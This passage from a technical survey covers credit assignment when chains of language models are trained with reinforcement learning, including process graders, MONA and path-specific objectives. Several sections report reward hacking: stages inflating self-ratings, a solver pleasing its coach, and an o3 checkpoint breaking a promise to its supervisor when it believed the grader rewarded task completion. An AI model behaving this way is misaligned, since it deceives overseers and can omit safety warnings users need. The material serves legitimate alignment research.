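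The labels also go out of date. MALT builds its tree once, with the original models, and then trains the three models separately. A criticism's label therefore reflects how useful it was to the refiner before its training.

On the MATH benchmark, the trained chain scored 15.66% higher, in relative terms, than the same base model working alone. That comparison includes the benefits of both having three stages and training them.

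### Two groups for two stages

Two later methods keep the sizes of the differences and use them to train a planner and an executor together. *JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) trains one model to divide a website task into subtasks and another to carry them out by clicking and typing. *AIGB-R1* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to choose a day's strategy for bidding on online advertisements and a small decision model, which is not a language model, to place the bids.

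Both use the same division of the reward table. If $r_{i,j}$ is the reward of run $j$ under plan $i$, $\bar r_i$ the plan's average and $\bar r$ the average of the whole table, then

$$r_{i,j} - \bar r = (\bar r_i - \bar r) + (r_{i,j} - \bar r_i).$$

The planner trains on the first part and the executor on the second. Dou and colleagues call their version D-GRPO (decoupled GRPO). They prove that the two parts are orthogonal, meaning their products add up to zero over the table, so the squares of the two parts add up to the total variation. For plans A and B the total is 2, of which 0.5 lies between the plans and 1.5 within them.

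But orthogonality holds for any table of numbers, even random ones, so it doesn't mean that the first part measures only the planner's contribution. Each plan's average still includes random variation from the executor, though averaging over the runs reduces it.

The two methods differ in what they do next. JHiMA-WebRL uses the two parts as they are, while D-GRPO divides each by its standard deviation. Applied to plans A and B, the rules give these credits:

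| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Success under A | Failure under A | Success under B | Failure under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| JHiMA-WebRL | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| D-GRPO | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

JHiMA-WebRL's credits equal C3's multiplied by 1/2 for the plans and 3/4 for the answers. As in MAGRPO, using the full group's mean as the baseline only shrinks the updates, and Mondal and Wang prove this for the planner. They use three plans and seven runs per plan, so the factors are 2/3 for the planner and 6/7 for the executor. This difference does no harm because the two models have separate weights. Apart from clipping large updates, JHiMA-WebRL leaves the shared objective unchanged.

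D-GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so with two plans the credits are always +1 and −1, whether the plans' averages are 0.75 and 0.25 or 0.51 and 0.49. A question where the choice of plan hardly matters therefore moves the planner as much as one where it determines the outcome, and when the choice hardly matters, most of the signal is noise. With three plans, as in AIGB-R1, the credits depend on the relative spacing of the averages but still not on the size of the gaps between them.

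AIGB-R1 also asks its planner for strategies that differ from one another. If the planner writes them together, the strategies in a group are not independent draws. The average used as one strategy's baseline then depends on that strategy, which violates the first condition for a valid baseline.

Even so, separating the two parts clearly helped in this system. In simulated auctions, AIGB-R1 scored 385 with D-GRPO and 348 with ordinary GRPO. It scored 371 when only the executor was trained, so training the planner as well with ordinary GRPO lowered the score. The number of sales differed much less (404 with D-GRPO and 393 with GRPO). The score is reduced when a sale costs more than the advertiser's limit, so most of D-GRPO's advantage came from keeping to the limits.

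The evidence for JHiMA-WebRL is weaker. The pair succeeded on 35.1% of 154 website tasks before any reinforcement learning, 33.4% after training only the executor, and 37.2% after joint training. Joint training gained about three tasks over the starting pair, and Mondal and Wang warn that differences of this size can come from variation between runs. They also did not train the pair on plain shared reward, so their comparison tests whether the planner should learn at all, but not whether it needs its own credit.

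### Crediting a plan with its best runs

A good strategy can get a poor result because the next stage carried it out badly. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for this by ignoring each strategy's worst runs. It trains one model both to write a strategy for a task and to carry it out step by step. The model samples four strategies and runs each eight times, and each strategy is credited with the average of its best four results.

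The best two of four results average 1 for plan A and 1/2 for plan B, so plan A's failure no longer lowers its score. This is useful if the failure was an accident of execution, but it also ignores failures that happen because a plan is hard to follow.

Taking the best half also changes the objective. If a strategy succeeds with probability $p$ in each of eight runs, the expected average of the best four results is 0.86 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.997 when $p$ is 0.8. Raising the success rate from 80% to 100% therefore adds almost nothing to the credit, although it eliminates every failure.

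When a task has partial scores, the rule can rank a plan above one with a higher mean score. A plan that always scores 0.8 gets a credit of 0.8. A plan that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a mean score of 0.5 but gets an average credit of 0.86, so training would favour it.

StraTA also departs from the policy gradient in how it selects strategies. The model tends to write strategies that are nearly alike, so StraTA draws 32 and keeps four that differ as much as possible in meaning. This makes comparisons more informative, but unusual strategies appear in training more often than the model would produce them, and StraTA does not reweight them. The model also reviews each run, and StraTA deducts a little from the reward for any step that the model judges to have neither followed the strategy nor helped.

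With a 7-billion-parameter model, StraTA succeeded on 84.2% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 71.5% for GRPO with the same number of runs. The GRPO agent wrote no strategy, so the comparison shows only the combined effect of StraTA's components. The main ablations vary the selection of diverse strategies and the deduction for useless steps, but all keep the best-half rule, so that rule's contribution is unknown.

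### Trees that train on one branch

A full tree contains many more messages than a method needs for one update. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System*, sample a complete tree but train on a small part of it. In their chain, which answers questions about long conversations, a builder extracts facts, a summariser condenses them, and a responder answers using the facts and the summary. Their method, TreeMem, gives each message the average reward of all the finished runs below it. It then keeps one random path from each builder message and standardises each stage's credits across those paths.

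The builder's credit works like the planner's in D-GRPO. The responder loses the tree's main benefit, because each answer's credit is its own reward compared with the rewards of answers based on other facts and summaries, as in ordinary GRPO. If TreeMem kept the successful answer under plan A and the successful answer under plan B, both would get a credit of 0, whereas comparing answers to the same plan gives +1/3 and +1. The summariser keeps some of the benefit, because averaging over several answers removes some of the responder's luck from its credit, but the builder's luck remains. As in GRPO, that luck adds only noise, while dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts.

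In the main test, on conversations of 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 64% with shared reward and 75% with TreeMem. When Mao and colleagues removed the tree-based credit from the builder alone, accuracy fell to 65%, and when they removed it from the summariser alone, to 62%. Most of the gain at this length therefore appeared only when both stages had their own credit. At 32,000 tokens, the same two changes lowered accuracy much less, from 69% to 65% and 67% respectively.

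In TreeMem, only the builder's reward includes a term for length, which is the length of its message divided by the length of the conversation. Mao and colleagues describe this as a penalty to stop the builder from copying the conversation word for word, but their formula adds the term to the reward, which would encourage copying. The plus sign is presumably a misprint. With a minus sign, leaving out a fact raises the builder's expected reward whenever the reduction in the penalty is larger than the expected loss from lower accuracy, even though the chain's reward doesn't depend on length.

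## Separate graders for each stage

A stage grader is a model, rule or person that scores one stage's message. TreeMem's length term is a very simple one, since it scores the builder's message without reference to the final answer. Stage graders can train a stage even when every run fails and a shared reward would give no update. They can also penalise things the final grader never reads, such as a plan that tells the writer to leave out a drug's risks.

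They do this by giving the stage a new objective. Let $g_k$ be the grader's score for stage $k$'s message and $\lambda$ the weight on that score. If training uses $R + \lambda g_k$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(R + \lambda g_k)\,\psi_k] = \nabla_{\theta_k} J + \lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\mathbb{E}[g_k].$$

If $g_k$ were a baseline, the second term would be zero. But a grader's score is supposed to depend on the message, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove the term. A bad grader therefore changes what the stage is trained to do, rather than only making training noisier as a bad baseline would.

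The exception is a grader whose score equals the advantage $A_k$ plus a term that depends only on the stage's input. Training on that score would leave the objective unchanged.

### Replacing, adding to or dividing the reward

A grader's score can replace the shared reward, add to it, or set each stage's share of it. Suppose plan A leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and plan B 60% of the time, but a grader that favors detailed plans gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.7. The table shows the planner's expected reward under each design.

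| Planner's reward | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Grader's score instead of the shared reward | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Shared reward plus 0.2 times the score | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Share of the reward equal to the score | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Adding the score is the design whose effect is easiest to limit. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.2 can't give the planner more credit for a plan whose pass rate is more than 20 points lower. Replacement has no such limit. Under division, the stages' credits still add up to $R$, but the planner can gain by taking a larger share of a smaller total, as it does here with plan B.

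*Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide a team's reward according to each agent's contribution. The method far outperformed earlier ones in simulated foraging and warehouse tasks. Those results give little evidence of how well a judge could divide credit between a plan and an answer.

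Yang and colleagues give the judge a smaller role. In their proposal, the Shapley value fixes each agent's credit $\phi$, and the judge only divides it among that agent's own $n$ messages. It labels each message $s_t = 1$, $0$ or $-1$, and the message receives

$$r_t = \phi\left(\frac{1}{n} + \lambda\,(s_t - \bar s)\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the agent's average label. With a credit of 0.3, $\lambda = 1/2$ and one message of each kind, the rewards are 0.25, 0.10 and −0.05. A wrong label moves credit between one agent's messages but takes nothing from another agent. In a chain where each stage writes a single message, $s_t$ equals $\bar s$, so the judge has no effect at all.

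### MAPPA

*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) replaces the shared reward with process rewards, which are scores for intermediate steps. In its method, MAPPA, a large language model called the coach scores each action from 0 to 10, based on the agent's role, its input, its output and any tool results. The coach is given the correct answer only when it scores the last agent's last action, so the earlier stages train on scores made without it.

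After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, MAPPA adds up an agent's scores from the current action onwards:

$$A_t = \sum_{u \ge t} \bigl(g_u - \beta D_u\bigr).$$

Here $D_u$ measures how far the model has drifted from its original version, and $\beta$ is 0.01. MAPPA then standardises these totals across the whole batch. Because the scores are never negative, the sum favours agents that take more turns. An agent that uses five turns, each scoring 0.6, starts with a total of 3.0, while one that finishes in a single excellent turn gets 0.9. One trained model learned to run code much more often, which may be because of this incentive or just because code is useful.

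The first test used a chain of a problem solver, a code executor and a verifier on competition mathematics. With 4-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 66.7% on 30 AIME problems and from 78.1% to 85.9% on 32 easier AMC problems. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, it rose from 24.2% to 29.2% on AIME and from 60.9% to 78.1% on AMC. The results come from single training runs, at the best checkpoint for each benchmark. Li, Ren and Yan compared the trained chains only with untrained ones, so it is unclear whether the coach did better than a shared reward would have.

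In the second test, a data engineer prepared a dataset, a modeler fitted a predictive model to it, and an analyst produced the predictions. The table covers 24 runs on six held-out tasks. Sixteen runs were on classification (predicting a category) and eight were on regression (predicting a number).

| | Before training | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all runs | 50.0% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
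| Success rate, classification | 43.8% | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Success rate, regression | 62.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Coach's score, data engineer | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.60 |
| Coach's score, modeler | 4.55 | 5.28 | 5.10 |
| Coach's score, analyst | 5.56 | 7.24 | 7.17 |

The data engineer's score fell while the chain was improving and rose while the chain was getting worse. With so few runs this could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if the coach's scores did not reflect each stage's effect on the result.

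The coach also gave higher scores on regression tasks, and Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit this. That explanation is doubtful because the agents do not choose their tasks, and a bonus given to every message on a regression task works like a baseline. The higher scores may also reflect better work, since regression runs succeeded more often from the start. Classification successes later fell from nine to seven.

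### SEPO

SEPO (self-evaluated credit for policy optimization) keeps the final verdict and lets the stages' opinions adjust it slightly. Li and colleagues, who also devised CCPO, use it with the same Thinker and Solver. An external checker gives the answer $R = +1$ or $-1$. Each stage then rates its own contribution and its partner's, choosing from a fixed set of levels. SEPO averages the two ratings of stage $i$ into $s_i$, with a weight of $\eta$ on the stage's rating of itself, and turns them into shares:

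$$w_i = \frac{s_i}{s_1 + s_2}, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} R + 0.2\,(w_i - \bar w_i) & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ R - 0.2\,(w_i - \bar w_i) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar w_i$ is the stage's average share over the runs on the same question. A stage with a larger share gets more of the credit for a success and more of the blame for a failure.

The adjustment is small. A stage's expected reward is 0.2 higher when it gets all the credit and none of the blame than when it gets the reverse. Raising the pass rate by 10 percentage points has the same effect, because the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer differ by 2.

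But this limit disappears if the optimiser divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences here as it does with CCPO's solo runs. Suppose four runs all pass and the Thinker's shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The factor of 0.2 cancels in the division, leaving credits of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. So on questions that the chain always passes or always fails, the stages train entirely on their own ratings, at full strength.

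If training also updates the text in which the stages state their ratings, the stages learn to claim a large share of the credit when the answer is probably right and to assign that share to their partner when it is probably wrong. Li and colleagues warn that such ratings can be exploitable. They present SEPO as an empirical method and offer no theoretical guarantee.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent under shared reward, then under SEPO, with GSPO as the optimiser.

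| Models | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57.8 / 59.2 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 42.5 / 35.0 | 46.2 / 46.5 | 16.2 / 16.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 87.0 / 87.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 82.5 / 85.0 | 73.3 / 73.3 | 27.9 / 26.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B with Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87.2 / 87.4 | 33.3 / 33.3 | 72.5 / 82.5 | 69.1 / 69.1 | 27.9 / 25.4 |

SEPO wins six comparisons, ties six and loses three. Its largest gain, on AMC 2023, comes from four problems out of 40. With one training run per method, these results are no real evidence that the ratings help.

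### MONA

Ignoring the final outcome can also be a safeguard. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, describes a way to train agents that act over several steps. Each step earns

$$r_t = r_t^I + r_t^A,$$

where $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improved the prospects for later ones. Training raises each step's own total and ignores all later rewards. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer approves of.

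In a chain that scores only the answer, the planner gets no immediate reward, so it is trained only on the overseer's approval. The writer acts last and is still trained on $R$. In the sleeping-pill example, the planner gets no reward for the instruction to leave out the risk of dependence unless the overseer reads and approves it, however well the resulting answers score. Training also gives the planner no incentive to develop a scheme that would raise later reward but that the overseer cannot understand.

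MONA does not prevent every kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. The planner can still mislead the overseer with a single plan, and the writer can still leave out the warning on its own. The paper describes this as trading hacking spread over several steps for hacking within one step, which is easier to address. The drawback is that a plan gets no credit if it works for reasons the overseer cannot see. If the overseer scored plans A and B at 0.5 and 0.7, MONA would train the planner to write B, even though B is the worse plan.

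MAPPA gives much the same kind of reward to upstream agents that act only once. But Li, Ren and Yan chose this reward to provide more feedback and do not present it as protection against hacking.

### Punishing the stage that repairs an error

Graders often look for the first mistake. OmegaPRM, which labels the reasoning steps of a single model, marks every step after the first error as wrong. Yang and colleagues object that in a team, this rule can penalise later agents for correcting the error.

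Suppose a plan gives the writer model the wrong dose of a drug. If everything after the error scores 0, an answer that corrects the dose scores the same as one that repeats it, so on average the score neither encourages nor discourages the correction. A grader that checks whether the writer followed the plan is worse. It gives the corrected answer 0 and the dangerous one 1, so training discourages the correction.

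MAPPA's scoring guide for data science can penalize an agent for another agent's failure. Li, Ren and Yan intend the coach to blame the upstream agent when a file is missing and to spare the downstream agent that needed it, but their guide assigns 4 to 5 points when an agent's own code has errors and only 2 to 3 when the code crashed because of an upstream failure. In one run shown in the paper, the analyst itself tried to retrain the model. The coach gave it 0.1 out of 1 and called the attempt "a severe misunderstanding of the agent's role". The low score was fair because the code would have crashed anyway, but the same criticism would apply to an analyst whose retraining worked and saved the run.

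Yang and colleagues suggest a second judge for failed runs, which would label whether each message after the first error steers the run back towards success. If the judge is accurate, its labels would distinguish messages that repair the error from those that repeat it.

### Learning to please a grader

A stage can also learn to do whatever its grader scores highly. In another of MAPPA's printed evaluations, the problem solver found the right approach to a geometry problem, abandoned it and got stuck. The coach still gave it 0.8 out of 1, mainly because the solver had tested and corrected one of its own assumptions. Training on such scores encourages visible self-correction whether or not it helps the next agent.

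It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is pursuing its developers' goals or its grader's approval, because the two usually call for the same actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes its grader wants. Their test has four steps:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
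2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and count how often each shows the behaviour.
4. They compare the two rates.

If $q_1$ is the rate when the grader supposedly likes the behaviour and $q_2$ the rate when the other party does, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \log\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}.$$

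A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

The documents have to cover both parties because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might then recognise that it is being tested.

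To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks, possibly because the original model already did.

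They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The behaviours were harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) grew during training. Preferences among those three changed much less. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

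Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

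| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. They considered several other explanations for the rise during training, including greater skill at absorbing documents, but found none sufficient.

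These models worked alone, so the experiments do not show that a stage grader has the same effect in a chain, but there is reason to expect that it would. Under a shared reward, a planner can raise its reward only through what the writer does with the plan. If the planner has its own grader, any wording that grader scores highly raises the planner's reward, even if the writer ignores it. The planner's text may not reveal that it was written to suit the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

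### Anchoring graders to the final outcome

Developers could address these problems by fitting a stage grader to the chain's results instead of trusting the grader's own judgment. In a survey of credit-assignment methods, Zhang likewise treats a judge's scores as proxies until someone calibrates them against real continuations or interventions.

The best test of the idea comes from Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*. Their method trains a local grader for each component of a system of language models, search tools and other programs. It samples two outputs from a component, finishes the run several times from each, and marks the output with the higher average final reward as $m^+$ and the other as $m^-$. The grader $g$ then learns to score $m^+$ higher by minimising

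$$-\log \sigma\bigl(g(h, m^+) - g(h, m^-)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. C3 makes the same kind of comparison, but Optimas stores the results in a model that can score new outputs without finishing the run. Because changing one component can change which outputs of the others are useful, Optimas collects new comparisons and updates the graders after each change. (*MASPRM* (2025) also describes a learned score for unfinished runs, but uses it to search for better answers and not to train the stages.)

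Across five systems, the fitted graders picked the output with the higher expected final reward 78.0% of the time on average, ranging from 65.3% for medical questions to 90.6% for code. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge with 20 examples, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. If training rewarded whichever output the grader preferred and the grader's mistakes were random, the average update would be 56% of a perfect grader's at 78% accuracy and essentially zero at 49.5%. Newer judges may do better, and MAPPA's coach sees tool results that help it, but Li, Ren and Yan did not measure how often their coach agreed with the outcome.

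Wu and colleagues also found in two controlled experiments that better-fitted graders led to higher final rewards. Optimas beat the best competing method on all five systems, with an average relative improvement of 11.9%. This is limited evidence about training chains, because much of the improvement came from changing prompts, settings and the choice of model, as well as weights. It is also limited because Optimas had a second check on the graders' mistakes: it accepted a change only if the change raised the final reward on a small validation set.

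Even a grader that ranks every pair correctly can push a stage in the wrong direction during training. Suppose three plans have pass rates of 0, 0.5 and 0.6, and the grader scores them 0, 1 and 10. A planner that always writes the second plan earns an average score of 1, while one that picks the first or third with equal probability earns 5, although its pass rate is 0.3 rather than 0.5. If the planner can learn to write only the third plan, the distortion eventually disappears, but until then the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order.

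Li, Ren and Yan proposed, but did not test, a looser form of anchoring in which a coach works backwards from the final outcome, assigning part of it to each action and passing the rest back to earlier ones. The parts should add up to roughly the whole outcome. This limits the total, but the split still depends on the coach's judgment, as in any method that divides the reward.

A well-anchored grader also learns the final grader's faults. In the question-answering system that Wu and colleagues examined, the final score was F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. The local grader learned to give short outputs higher scores, and the optimised prompt then limited their length. That may do no harm for factual questions with short reference answers. But if the final grader gave low scores to long warnings about sleeping pills, the same procedure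 would teach the planner's grader to give higher scores to plans that leave the warnings out.

Anchoring a stage grader to the final reward works against the purpose of MONA. The better the stage grader predicts the final reward, the closer its training signal comes to that of the shared reward, with less noise but the same objective. A grader meant to stop the planner from exploiting the final grader's mistakes has to avoid making the same mistakes.

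## Withholding reward terms and freezing stages

Developers can change a stage's objective without adding a grader, by leaving part of the shared reward out of that stage's training. Suppose the shared reward is a task score minus a penalty, $R = T - P$. The score might be the grader's verdict on the answer, and the penalty might depend on the answer's length or on what a monitor finds in it. Stage $k$ then trains on

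$$R_k = T - w_k P,$$

where $w_k$ is 1 if the stage pays the penalty and 0 if it doesn't. Its average update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R_k\,\psi_k] = \nabla_{\theta_k}\mathbb{E}[T] - w_k\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\mathbb{E}[P].$$

Suppose brief plans lead to an average score of 0.80 and a length penalty of 0.10, while detailed plans lead to a score of 0.85 and a penalty of 0.20. The shared reward, score minus penalty, is 0.70 for brief plans and 0.65 for detailed ones. A planner trained on the score alone learns to write detailed plans, and the shared reward falls as it does so.

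If only the writer pays the penalty, the planner climbs $\mathbb{E}[T]$ and the writer climbs $\mathbb{E}[T-P]$. For both to be climbing some single function, its mixed second derivative would have to come out the same whichever stage's weights one differentiates by first. That requires

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}\,\mathbb{E}[P] = 0,$$

which means that the planner's effect on the average penalty is the same however the writer writes. This almost never holds when the penalty depends on the answer, because the plan affects the answer only through the writer. One stage's progress can then undo the other's, and there is no general guarantee that any single number rises, even with small steps and no noise.

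Withholding a penalty from a stage doesn't change that stage's average update if the stage cannot affect the penalty. For example, a penalty on the plan's length is already fixed when the writer starts, so it acts only as a baseline in the writer's reward. Withholding a penalty on the stage's own message or a later one does change the average update.

### Penalties for a rewriter, a selector and a generator

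Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each stage its own penalty in a chain that answers questions from Wikipedia. A query rewriter splits the question into sub-questions, and a fixed search program finds ten documents. A selector picks the useful ones, and a generator writes the answer. In their method, MMOA-RAG, all three trained stages receive the answer's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, minus a penalty of their own:

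| Stage | Penalty | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | 0.5 | More than four sub-questions |
| Document selector | 1 | Repeated documents or the wrong format |
| Answer generator | 0.5 | Answer longer than a set limit |

These penalties are close to hard limits. A fifth sub-question is worthwhile only if it raises the expected F1 score by more than 0.5, and no improvement in F1 can outweigh the selector's penalty. Leaving the rewriter's penalty out of the selector's and generator's rewards does no harm, because the sub-questions are already written when those two models act. But if the rewriter's sub-questions bring back documents that lead the generator to write too much, only the generator is penalized. This distortion is probably small, since the penalties are zero on most runs.

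Joint training raised the chain's F1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, from 44.7 with supervised training alone to 48.3. The experiments vary which stages are trained but not which penalties apply to them, so they don't show whether the penalties helped.

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) divides the reward more unevenly. Its main agent delegates searches to a sub-agent and then answers. The main agent's reward gives a weight of 0.9 to the correctness of the answer and 0.1 to valid formatting. The sub-agent's reward gives 0.4 to correctness, 0.1 to formatting, and 0.5 to a language model's rating of the search. According to the paper, too much weight on the final answer penalizes good searches for the main agent's mistakes, while too much on the rating encourages searches that score well without helping. The first problem is noise that would average out over more runs,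 but the second would remain.

### Path-specific objectives

Sometimes the aim is to stop a model from raising its reward by a particular means. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as the political views of a recommendation system's users. Their method removes the incentive to influence those views, rather than trying to reward the right ones.

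Let $Z$ be the delicate part and $\bar a$ a default action. The method scores an action $a$ by the reward it would earn if $Z$ developed as it would have after the default action:

$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

Effects that reach the reward by other routes still count toward the agent's objective. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent would have to push them into the river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes them. The path-specific agent values the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

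Withholding a penalty from the planner is a simple case of this method. Treat the monitor's verdict as the delicate part, and fix it at the verdict that a default plan would have led to. The penalty then no longer depends on the plan, so it drops out of the average update and leaves only the slope of $\mathbb{E}[T]$. The two approaches differ if the verdict also affects the score, for instance because a flagged answer goes back for rewriting before anyone grades it. Leaving out $P$ would not close that route. A path-specific objective would, but it needs a run from a default plan to supply the verdict. (MONA cuts far more, since it ignores every later effect of a step except those its overseer anticipates.)

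Removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommendation system whose users grow to like whatever topics they see. The method added less than 15% to training time and caused no meaningful loss of accuracy. It slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. In the sleeping-pill example, a planner with no incentive to influence the monitor's verdict would still learn to leave out the risk of dependence if the grader scores short answers higher.

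The designers also need a causal graph of the system and have to decide which parts of it are delicate. Experiments alone generally can't identify path-specific effects that extend over several steps, but simulations can. Both the graph and the simulations are easier to produce for a text-only chain, because the order of the stages gives most of the graph and developers can replay a run with one message changed.

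### Training one stage at a time

Freezing a stage means keeping its weights fixed while another stage trains. The frozen stages become part of the training stage's environment, and the training stage's average update is still the gradient of $J$ with respect to its own weights. If the stages take turns training on the same reward, every turn optimizes the same objective, whereas withholding a reward term changes the objective. Freezing doesn't make a stage's output less variable, so a writer whose output is careless half the time still adds as much noise to the planner's credit as before. Freezing the writer helps because the planner no longer has to adapt to a writer that keeps changing.

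The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system from the company Moonshot in which an orchestrator divides a task into subtasks and creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and used frozen checkpoints of earlier models as sub-agents, first small ones and later larger ones. According to the report, Moonshot froze the sub-agents to avoid ambiguous credit assignment and unstable training. Freezing prevents misplaced credit from changing the sub-agents, but the orchestrator's credit still depends on chance variation in their outputs. Kimi's user page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the system to a football team in which only the coach trains. Zhang calls it the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats its published scale as a company claim that nobody has independently reproduced.

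The orchestrator's reward also had two temporary terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards creating sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. This reward could encourage it to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights of both terms to zero, leaving only the task result, $r_{\text{perf}}$, at the end of training.

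Qiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Intelligence Agent*, trained a research system in which a Planner writes a search plan and an Executor carries it out with search tools. The Executor trains first with the Planner frozen, and then the Planner trains with the Executor frozen. Qiao and colleagues call this schedule alternating, although each model gets only one turn before testing. During testing, the Planner keeps learning while the Executor stays fixed.

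The two turns use different rewards:

| Reward for | Executor | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Correct first answer, before any revision | – | 0.2 |
| Successful tool call | 0.2 | – |
| Revising the plan only when the first answer is wrong | – | 0.05 |
| Correct format | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The Planner's reward rose more slowly than the Executor's, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to indirect and unstable feedback. The Executor's weights were fixed while the Planner trained, so weight changes cannot explain the instability, but randomness in the Executor's behavior could. The two models also trained on different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

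A trained Planner with 8 billion parameters beat an untrained one with 32 billion by an average of 2.4 percentage points on seven benchmarks with images and 1.7 points on four with text only. Learning during testing added another 2.6 and 3.2 points, respectively. The main ablations don't include joint training, so they don't show whether training the models in turns was better than training them together. Developers can't change the weights of a model they use through another company's service, so they have to keep it frozen. Adding the Planner and its memory of past searches raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 6.4 points with GPT-5.4 as the Executor and by 1.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

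### The cost of freezing

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* compares training both agents with training only the main agent while the sub-agent stays frozen, starting from the same checkpoint. Joint training gave better results on three research benchmarks. However, it also updated a second model, the sub-agent, and gave it feedback from its own grader. Some of the gain may therefore come from the sub-agent getting better at searching, rather than from the two agents learning to work together.

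In MMOA-RAG, performance fell when any of the three stages was left out of joint training. Leaving out the selector lowered performance least, which Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute to the generator learning to ignore irrelevant documents. Leaving out the generator lowered it most on AmbigQA, a set of questions that usually need only one fact.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, studied what the stages learn from training together. They ran 36 experiments on mathematics and code, with three workflows and three model sizes. For comparison, they trained a single model alone and then used it in every role. In two of the three workflows, that model did at least as well as the jointly trained roles.

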